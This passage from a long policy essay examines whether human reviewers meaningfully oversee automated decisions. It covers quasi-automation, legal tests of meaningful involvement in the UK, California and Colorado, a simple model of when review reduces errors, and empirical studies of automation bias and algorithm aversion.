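One reviewer can fill several of these roles, but they call for different people and working conditions. In the loan case, a reviewer who corrects mistakes needs statistics on past overrides and should mostly leave the score alone. A reviewer who protects dignity needs time to talk to the applicant, even if the conversation rarely changes the result. If the reviewer's role is to slow the bank down, a long queue shows that the review is working. Nobody can judge a reviewer's performance without knowing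 which of these roles the law was meant to create. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also call the vocabulary of humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and in "oversight" vexingly ambiguous.

Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of people and software, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors, and specify the human's role. This criticism means that a law based on all four arguments at once is likely to serve none of them well, but it doesn't defeat any of the arguments.

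### Before, after and above the loop

In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025) draws a more radical conclusion from similar premises. National courts and regulators have contradicted one another even on what counts as a solely automated decision, and in Adams-Prassl's view the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling added to the confusion. Adams-Prassl thinks this was nearly inevitable, because a single rule covering consumer finance, health care and public services will be too general to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* reviews the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts" and that the law should foster human agency by other means, which a person in the loop cannot achieve alone.

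Adams-Prassl's proposals would involve people at other points. Before the loop, the people a system will affect would help shape it. After the loop, they could challenge individual decisions. Above the loop, someone would regularly review the system's overall effects. Software could still be barred from making particular decisions.

"On all counts" is probably too strong. *Removing the Right to Human Review*, written by the British campaign group Open Rights Group to oppose an earlier plan to scrap Article 22, credits the article with helping to undo automated exam grades in 2020. Norway's data protection authority moved to have pupils' grades corrected, and the British government soon dropped its own grading algorithm while facing a legal challenge. This is a campaigner's account, and the British government had more than one reason to retreat. Still, it suggests that a right held by individuals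 can sometimes end a bad system for everyone, which Huq's contrast between individual and general remedies doesn't allow for.

The proposals would give the loan applicant protections that Article 22 lacks. Before the loop, a patients' group could have argued to the people able to change the scorecard that payments missed in hospital should not lower a score by 30 points. Above the loop, a yearly review might show that the bank was refusing many people for this reason. Neither would help an applicant whose problem nobody had foreseen. That applicant needs the challenge after the loop, which somebody has to consider. Adams-Prassl would therefore drop the general rule that a person must take the decision, but would still need someone with the power to reverse it. Huq's worry about wealthy and persistent appellants applies here too, so the review above the loop should also record who appeals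 and who wins.

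## What counts as meaningful human involvement

A law on solely automated decisions stops applying once a person takes part in the decision, unless the law sets some standard for what that person must do. Without a standard, an organisation could avoid the law by paying somebody to rubber-stamp whatever the software produces. Ben Wagner (2019) called such rubber-stamping "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*.

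Wagner thought that quasi-automation harmed both the people affected by a decision and the human involved in making it. Affected people lost the safeguards for automated decisions because, on paper, a human had decided. The human involved took the blame for mistakes they had little chance of preventing, as the captain of the USS *John S. McCain* did. The software stayed unchanged because nobody held it responsible.

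### Searches at the border

Wagner's most detailed case comes from European border policing in the 2010s. Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking. Police systems analysed these records, along with social media data bought from private companies, to estimate how likely each passenger was to belong to a group such as drug smugglers. Officers set a probability threshold and searched passengers above it at the border.

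In theory, an officer decided whether to carry out each search the software suggested. Wagner doubted that officers could really ignore a suggestion, partly because they had so little time. According to Frontex, the EU's border agency, guards had an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. Wagner considered it highly unlikely that they would have much longer to assess the result of an automated system. The police also used the searches to test the software, and even a search that found nothing gave them data, which they lost if an officer skipped it. People with knowledge of these systems told Wagner that an officer was very unlikely to disregard an individual lead.

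Some officers could change the software itself. They might add a variable, such as whether a passenger had paid for the ticket in cash, and see whether they caught more smugglers that day. But these changes affected only later passengers.

People introducing the system in several EU countries told Wagner that officers were personally liable for mistakes. No comparable rules made the software's developers liable. An innocent passenger could therefore complain about an officer who had little choice, but could not invoke the rules on solely automated decisions, because the officer had formally made the decision.

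The evidence for this account is fairly thin. Frontex's 12-second figure was the time for judging a traveller, and officers with a list of flagged passengers may have had longer to look at each name. Wagner gives no count of how often officers declined a suggestion, and bases the claim that they almost never did on private conversations. The case explains well how quasi-automation can arise, but it doesn't establish how common it was.

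Wagner saw a similar problem at Facebook, whose moderators then had a few seconds for each post. Some workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. Software decided which complaints reached moderators, partly by counting how many users had complained, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspected that Facebook employed moderators partly to suggest that people were in control. Drivers of partly automated cars could also do little about a sudden hazard, because in studies from the time they needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately.

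### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. A process is more suspect if the human has only seconds per case, little training, or no help with distressing or tiring work. It is also more suspect if the human has to adapt to the system instead of the system serving the human. The human needs access to all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision, and should use that authority regularly. Finally, the more liability the human carries, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take the blame.

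Liability alone is a doubtful sign that a reviewer is a rubber stamp. Surgeons carry heavy liability and still exercise their own judgment, and a reviewer who could be sued has a good reason to read the file carefully. Liability is suspicious mainly when the reviewer has little power, which the other criteria already cover.

Regular disagreement with the system is also hard to use as a test of meaningful involvement. If the scores are reliable, even a careful reviewer will seldom overrule them, and a careless one could reverse every twentieth decision to look independent. An extreme record is still informative, because someone who has approved 10,000 refusals in a row has probably not been reading them.

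Wagner set no thresholds, so the criteria cannot settle a borderline case. Their main advantage is that an inspector can check most of them from staffing levels, training records and cases per shift, without guessing what a reviewer was thinking.

Wagner wanted the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation, and the law to stop assuming that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Wagner's model was aviation, where a 2014 EU regulation calls for a "just culture" in which pilots and other front-line staff are punished for gross negligence and wilful violations, but not for mistakes in keeping with their experience and training. Investigators can then concentrate on what went wrong in the system as a whole.

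### Three legal tests

The EU's data protection regulators had already tried to rule out rubber-stamping in 2017. Their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, which Wagner drew on, recognise human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain, California and Colorado have since put a similar standard into legislation or binding rules.

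Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets safeguards for decisions with no meaningful human involvement but doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person from their data. The regulator, the ICO, lists five conditions for the human in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. These may change, because the ICO put the draft out for consultation and said it would publish a final version with a revised impact assessment.

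California's three conditions are part of its rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, compares these rules with Colorado's. Colorado's definition is in *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), which the governor signed in May 2026. All three tests concern the reviewer's authority, understanding and evidence, but passing the test has a different legal effect in Colorado.

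| | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions the law covers | Those based solely on automated processing | Those where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Those that a system's output materially influences |
| Status of the test | Statute, with draft guidance on the details | Final regulations | Statute, with rules adopted in November 2026 |
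| Reviewer's authority | Influence over the outcome, and discretion to alter it | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of their analysis | Authority to approve, modify or override the decision |
| Reviewer's understanding | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Training, and information on the system's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors |
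| What the reviewer must consider | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence, without defaulting to the output |
| When the reviewer acts | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | While making the decision | After an adverse outcome, if the affected person asks |
| If the reviewer passes the test | The safeguards do not apply | The rules do not apply | The organisation has met its duty to provide a review |

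The ICO's draft gives the most detail on what doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens before the system decides about anyone. Entering the data doesn't count if the software does everything after that. Occasional spot-checks aren't enough, because some cases would go unchecked. The ICO also expects organisations to keep a record of what the human did.

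Under the draft, a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. A bank's rule to decline everyone with a score under 230 probably would not count as this kind of rule, because calculating the score already evaluates the applicant.

The evidence a reviewer must consider matters most to the car-loan applicant, because the score of 190 did not take the applicant's hospital stay into account. A British reviewer could arguably meet the conditions in the ICO's draft by rereading the file that produced the score, although the ICO's list is not exhaustive. The wording in California and Colorado is broad enough to include a hospital discharge letter, if the applicant has had a chance to send it.

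### One lender under three laws

Suppose a lender requires an employee to approve every refusal before the letter goes out. If the employee reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day without breaks, each one gets an average of 72 seconds.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time for human review. In 72 seconds, a trained employee could read a short credit file and check that the points add up, but could not call the applicant to ask why the payments stopped. The file contains no discharge letter because nobody has asked for one.

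In Britain, the decision is solely automated if the employee only clicks "confirm". The lender then owes the applicant the Act's safeguards, which include a chance to give their side. If the employee is trained, reads each file and sometimes reverses a refusal, the decision is probably not solely automated, in which case the lender owes the applicant none of these safeguards.

This applicant may therefore be better off with the careless employee. A careful employee can't consider a hospital stay they don't know about, and the lender has to let the applicant explain only if the employee was careless. The test is meant to stop organisations from evading the safeguards, but it also takes them away from people whose reviewer did a competent job with incomplete information.

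A cautious lender would offer the safeguards for solely automated decisions to everyone. The ICO's conditions apply to each decision separately, so if an employee reads 370 files properly and rushes the last 30, those 30 people have received solely automated decisions, and the lender probably can't tell who they are. The ICO similarly advises organisations that can't reliably identify who would suffer significant effects to protect everyone.

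California's rules have the same weakness. Software "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement, and an employee counts as involved only if they meet the three conditions. If the employee is careful, the lender falls outside the rules and need not offer the applicant an opt-out or an appeal. The rules do cover the lender if the employee is careless, unless the state's exemptions for federally regulated financial data apply. In 72 seconds, the employee seems least likely to meet the requirement to analyse the output along with any other relevant information, though the lender could reply that its file held nothing else.

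In Colorado, the employee's involvement makes almost no difference to whether the law applies. A system "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A score of 190 against a threshold of 230 clearly meets this test. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. The lender must therefore tell applicants that it uses the system and, within 30 days of refusing someone, explain the system's role. Refused applicants can ask for help correcting inaccurate data and for a meaningful human review.

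The correction right does not help this applicant, because the missed payments are accurate and the Act does not require companies to correct scores. The review could help, because the reviewer must consider relevant evidence and would have to read the discharge letter if the applicant sent it. The 72 seconds the employee spent do not count as that review, because they came before the applicant could ask for one.

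Companies can fairly object that, under this design, a lender whose staff already examine every file carefully must offer another review to people whose cases a competent employee has just seen. The best reply is that the employee heard nothing from the applicant. The lender would also have to repeat the review only for people who ask. If 20 of the 400 ask and each review takes 20 minutes, one more employee could handle them in under seven hours.

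The meaning of "materially influence" was still in dispute in the autumn. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the state's October draft rules presumed influence whenever the decision-maker had seen a score and the decision matched it, though companies could try to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a hearing that month disagreed about cases where the software and an independent human reach the same result. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision under the adopted rules if the person responsible reviews its output, which would cover the lender.

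Participants also disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by its effect on the outcome. Quality is the better standard, because a genuine review can still end in a refusal. But quality is harder to prove, and a lender could claim that its reviews are good even if they never change a decision.

### The limits of Colorado's right

Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, which never took effect, focused mainly on fairness. It required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as well as yearly impact assessments. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new Act drops both requirements and concentrates on notice, correction and human review. The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new Act does less to prevent discrimination than the 2024 law would have, but it gives a refused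 applicant a way to influence the decision.

The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors in the adopted rules, including potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence, which makes a blanket refusal risky. But the availability of qualified staff depends partly on how many the company chose to train, so a lender with fewer reviewers would have a better excuse to decline. This rewards understaffing unless the attorney general looks into the reasons for it.

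Colorado's August draft rules would have barred reviewers from using automated decision-making technology in their reviews, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. It is unclear whether the adopted rules kept this ban. Even if they did, the ban may not cover a language model that condenses an applicant's letter for the reviewer, because the Act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review.

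Refused applicants everywhere cannot tell what kind of review took place, a problem the August draft also addressed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the notice of an adverse outcome to describe the roles of both the software and any human reviewer. But even a truthful notice could state that the lender's employee reviewed the score and omit the 72 seconds.

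Many other decisions fall outside the Act. It excludes most fraud prevention, and it excludes content moderation, so it would not cover Facebook's moderators. The Act does cover decisions about public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Department's view that state and local governments are not bound by it, only encouraged to comply. A private contractor that helps decide on benefits might still be covered.

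Companies must comply with the Act for decisions made from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, and both sides asked for an order that restricts the attorney general in the meantime. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The state adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, so xAI has until 17 December.

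An applicant whose lender wrongly declines a review cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the Department's work on the Act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee.

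The Department also announced that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and leaves its key terms undefined. The Chamber wanted at least a year's delay or a formal grace period. The promise is also bad for applicants, because a lender's hurried reviews are unlikely to look like egregious violations.

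### What British organisations report

*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, concludes that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. In 2024, 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported using automated decision-making. But the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead.

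The ICO concludes too quickly that full automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. The border police's software was also decision support on paper, but Wagner argued that officers followed it anyway. Organisations also have a reason to call a system decision support, because a system that only supports decisions does not trigger the safeguards.

In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% said they check them significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. If the 67% are part of the 84%, then about one organisation in six checks outputs but not significantly, which would hardly meet the ICO's conditions. However, the survey relied on self-assessment and covered all uses of AI, including many that involve no decision about a person.

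The figures for finance are harder to interpret. Three-quarters of British financial firms used AI in 2024, and 55% of their applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The ICO defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, so either the 55% is based on a looser definition or many of the humans involved do very little, and the assessment does not make clear which.

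None of these surveys recorded how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they change the result. The government already publishes a register of algorithmic tools, which listed more than 100 in November 2025, including one that gives risk scores to claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit. If each entry also showed how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and what share they overturn, claimants could work out whether anyone had time to read their file.

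## Whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

A reviewer with the training, time and authority that the law requires can still make a system's decisions worse, because people reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Legal tests of meaningful involvement assess the reviewer's working conditions rather than whether the review reduces mistakes, which it often doesn't.

### When review reduces errors

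Suppose a system gives the wrong output in a share e of cases. A reviewer reverses wrong outputs with probability d and right outputs with probability f. The mistakes that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

Final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore improves accuracy only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A human reviewer then reverses 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That corrects 30 mistakes but creates 45 new ones, because there are nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones. The review raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

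The condition can be rearranged as e > f/(d + f), so a reviewer reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above that threshold. For this reviewer the threshold is 5/35, or about 14%. They would lower a system's error rate from 20% to 18%, but raise a 5% error rate to more than 8%. A reviewer who reduces errors can therefore start adding them if the software improves and the reviewer's habits stay the same. The accusations made by MIDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, were wrong so often that almost any review would have helped.

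Like the earlier count of appeals, the model treats all mistakes as equally serious. It also assumes that someone can tell which outputs were wrong, which is often impossible. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and it lowers d in the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Someone prone to automation bias can also show algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, which raises f.

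In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on the food stamp rules, such as whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so that they were correct for 53% of questions for some caseworkers and for all of them for others.

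The chatbots' suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with the best chatbots got 76%. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers answered 38% correctly. A right suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers apparently gave up answers they would have gotten right on their own.

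The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. They answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly when the chatbot was always right. They reported following suggestions about 70% of the time regardless of quality, and their impression of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

On the 35 questions, caseworkers given a wrong suggestion still found the right answer a little under a fifth of the time, and those given a right suggestion answered wrongly 27% of the time. Under the model, caseworkers with these rates would improve on the chatbot only if it got nearly 60% or more of such questions wrong. The questions were unusually hard, though, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up. These caseworkers also advise claimants rather than decide claims, and an official who specialises in one benefit would probably do better.

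Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public and a group of West Point cadets made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI in 67 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

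The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A single rate measured in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers behave at a particular bank.

### Lenders who discounted the advice and still absorbed its bias

The experiment closest to the car loan comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Half worked in banking and made lending decisions, and the other half made hiring decisions. Many of the results combine the two groups.

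The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, invested it for a return of 300 and chose how much to pay back. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. The bankers earned real money based on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

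Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have made little difference, because participants followed the two models equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender bias but left the nationality bias. The generic model produced discrimination against women and Italians.

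Yet hardly anyone followed the models blindly. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Sceptical reviewers therefore cannot be relied on to filter out discrimination, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over many choices, is enough to disadvantage a group even if every reviewer feels independent.

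The participants' own preferences also mattered. Gaudeul and colleagues place their study alongside earlier research, including a 2023 article by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public officials, that suggests people rely on advice selectively, when it supports what they already believe. This is a particular problem for review, because reviewers are least likely to correct errors that match their own prejudices.

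### Reviewers with information of their own

Field studies are more encouraging, especially where the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide each weekday morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

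Children in the households with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. The share of families investigated stayed the same, so the teams had chosen better which ones to visit, and not simply by investigating the high scorers.

The score was based mostly on a family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation. The workers read the allegation and used the score to put it in context. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That estimate relies on a simulation, because the law and caution ruled out letting the software decide alone.

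Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 hearings in a Wisconsin bail court, where a judge either required cash bail or released the arrestee without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received a recommendation from a risk assessment based on age and criminal history. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of the cases where they hadn't seen it and 25% of those where they had. Seeing it did not change the error rate.

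If the court had always followed the tool, it would have made more mistakes than the judge did, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no crime if released. The researchers could estimate only a range for the difference, because nobody can observe what a person would have done under the other decision. Even so, the judge did better than the tool, and seeing its recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions.

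Human judgement can also reduce the effect of arbitrary differences between scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models to predict admission to a selective American university. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed sharply. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and there was no cutoff score for admission. The result doesn't prove that their decisions were good, because admissions have no agreed right answer and a university that ignored the scores entirely would have got the same result.

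Older studies fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues describe two on Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced a similar child-protection score before Colorado did. In one, call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the model's terms, their d was higher than their f. In the other study, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 20% with the algorithm alone, and workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%.

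Green and Chen found in a 2019 laboratory experiment that people who saw risk scores for defendants predicted the defendants' behaviour better than people without scores, but significantly worse than the scores alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, adds that the effect of the advice on high-risk defendants differed by race. It also mentions a study in which some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked.

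Extra discretion can be used unfairly. Kentucky used risk scores to set recommended bail defaults, and judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The judges presumably had information about each case that the score left out, so having more information does not guarantee that people will use it fairly.

### Green's case against oversight rules

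Ben Green, co-author of the laboratory experiment on risk scores, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms do harm. These laws let an agency use a risky system if a person supervises it, but Green thinks people are mostly unable to supervise in the way the laws assume. The requirement is then met only on paper, and the law makes a flawed system look safe. Like Wagner, Green also thinks the official takes the blame when something goes wrong, while the agency and the company that sold the system escape it. Green would instead require agencies to show, before using a system, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

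Levitina (2024) writes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR makes the deployer responsible for providing meaningful human involvement but sets no standard for the quality of the human's decisions. A company might therefore focus on appearing to comply, which Levitina calls "compliance washing". The affected person has to rely on whichever reviewer the company supplies.

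Green's claim about people's abilities is the weakest step in his argument. It fits the caseworkers in Los Angeles and the bankers in the European experiment, who had little information that the software lacked. It fits the Colorado social workers and the Wisconsin judge much less well. A law that assumed all reviewers were useless would have led to worse decisions for some children in Colorado.

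The point about legitimacy holds even if some reviewers are good, because a deployer can meet the legal conditions whether its reviewers are excellent or poor, and it doesn't have to measure d or f to find out which. The claim about blame is harder to test. None of these experiments examined who was held responsible after a mistake, and the evidence consists mainly of cases such as Wagner's border officers.

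### What improves review

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their mistakes were larger under pressure. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so the suggestions did not save time or prompt extra checking.

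A trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance office offers indirect support for giving reviewers more time. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight adjudicators write follow-up questions for old claims from people who had quit their jobs. In alternate weeks, a language model helped them by suggesting topics and drafting questions. Quality-control staff compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The model did not improve quality overall and saved an average of four seconds. But the staff preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the model to the questions the office had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. One possible explanation is that the adjudicators in the trial had more time because they had no backlog to clear. They may also have been more expert than their colleagues, or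 have taken more care because researchers were watching.

Of the remedies discussed here, giving reviewers independent information has the best evidence, which comes from the Colorado child-protection trial, the Allegheny screeners and the judges who outperformed the algorithm. It is also the only one that should both raise d and lower f, because a reviewer who knows a relevant fact can recognise bad outputs as well as good ones. A reviewer who only rereads the credit file behind a score of 190 does not have this advantage.

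Training people on a system's known errors might help them correct its decisions, but this has hardly been tested. Before the child-protection trial, the county's workers studied examples of misleading scores. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though the law required an investigation. A child with a long history would get a high score even if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. Every team had this training, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. General experience doesn't seem to be a substitute, because the caseworkers' years in the job were only weakly related to their accuracy. General warnings may not be a substitute either, since Gosciak and colleagues cite limited evidence that they work and a risk that they also reduce trust in good advice.

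Deciding before seeing the score is better supported. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, because the medical experts made their own estimates first and still gave up correct answers. Deciding first may also make people defend their initial answer against good advice. Suppose it raised the earlier reviewer's d from 30% to 50% and their f from 5% to 8%. With a system that errs in 10% of cases, the final error would be 12.2%, worse than before. The practice is therefore most useful when the system is poor or when reviewers have their own information to base a first answer on. The Colorado teams, for example, had such information because they heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score.

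Auditors can check whether any of this is working, but not from override rates alone. The reviewer in the example reverses 75 of 1,000 decisions, 30 rightly and 45 wrongly. Another reviewer who caught 75 of the 100 mistakes and reversed no correct decisions would have the same override rate, but would cut the error rate to 2.5%. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to re-examine a sample of their cases, including some they left unchanged. State and federal teams already do something similar for Colorado's unemployment system, reviewing a random sample of its decisions each quarter. The Kentucky result suggests that auditors should also compare overrides between groups.

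Reviewers rarely receive such results. The professionals in the European experiment said they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, along with training and continuous monitoring. These recommendations follow from the experiment, which didn't test them.

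### Being right and being heard

All of these studies measure the quality of a decision or the influence of a score on it. A law that requires human review may also be meant to give the affected person a hearing, and the review could succeed or fail at that whether or not it improves accuracy.

| Study | What the researchers measured | How the affected person could be heard |
|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues, food stamps | Correct answers | Not at all, because the clients were hypothetical |
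| Gaudeul and colleagues, lending and hiring | Bias in the choice of applicants | Not at all beyond the six listed characteristics |
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Children's hospital visits | Only if the team decided to investigate |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail | Errors in bail decisions | At the court hearing, with or without the tool |
| Lee and colleagues, university admission | Effect of the score on admission | Through the application essays |
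| Magesh and colleagues, unemployment benefit | Quality and speed of follow-up questions | By answering the questions, though the trial used old claims |

The child-protection trial had the clearest gain in accuracy, but the families had no part in the decisions. Families that the team chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. There is good reason not to tell them, since a warning could put a child in danger, but the trial shows that review can improve accuracy without giving the families a hearing. In the bail court, by contrast, the arrestee appeared before a judge who could depart from the recommendation, but the recommendation made no difference to the number of mistakes.

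When someone claims unemployment benefits, they explain why they left the job, the former employer may dispute it, and the adjudicator asks questions until the facts are clear enough to decide. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. In a trial that used old claims, a language model suggested questions for the adjudicator to ask, which raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. More questions may draw out a fact that matters, or they may only burden somebody who is waiting for money. The trial can't show which, because no claimant answered the new questions.

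The car-loan lender could train a reviewer who catches 60% of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturns only 1% of its correct decisions. If the software errs in 10% of cases, this reviewer would cut the error rate to 4.9%, and might never open an applicant's letter. The applicant could benefit if theirs was one of the corrected decisions, but would have had no more influence than before. A different reviewer might read every letter carefully, believe too many of them and raise the error rate.

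The two aims still overlap, because independent information is the best-supported way to improve review and the applicant is often the only person who has it. Some applicants will exaggerate, but a discharge letter is easy to check, and a reviewer who asks for one gains information that the automated system lacked, as the Colorado teams had information that their score lacked.

A lender could test this by inviting a random half of its rejected applicants to explain their circumstances, then having a reviewer reconsider every rejection. If the reviewer approved more people in the invited half, and those approved repaid as well as the lender's other borrowers, hearing from applicants would have made the lender's decisions more accurate.

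## Explaining, contesting and changing a decision

A person affected by an automated decision can have several powers over it. One is knowing the reasons. A refused applicant who is invited to explain their circumstances can do so usefully only if they know what counted against them. Another is contestation, which means challenging the decision before someone who must consider the challenge and can reverse it. A third is recourse, the ability to get a different result from the same system by acting, for example by earning more and applying again.

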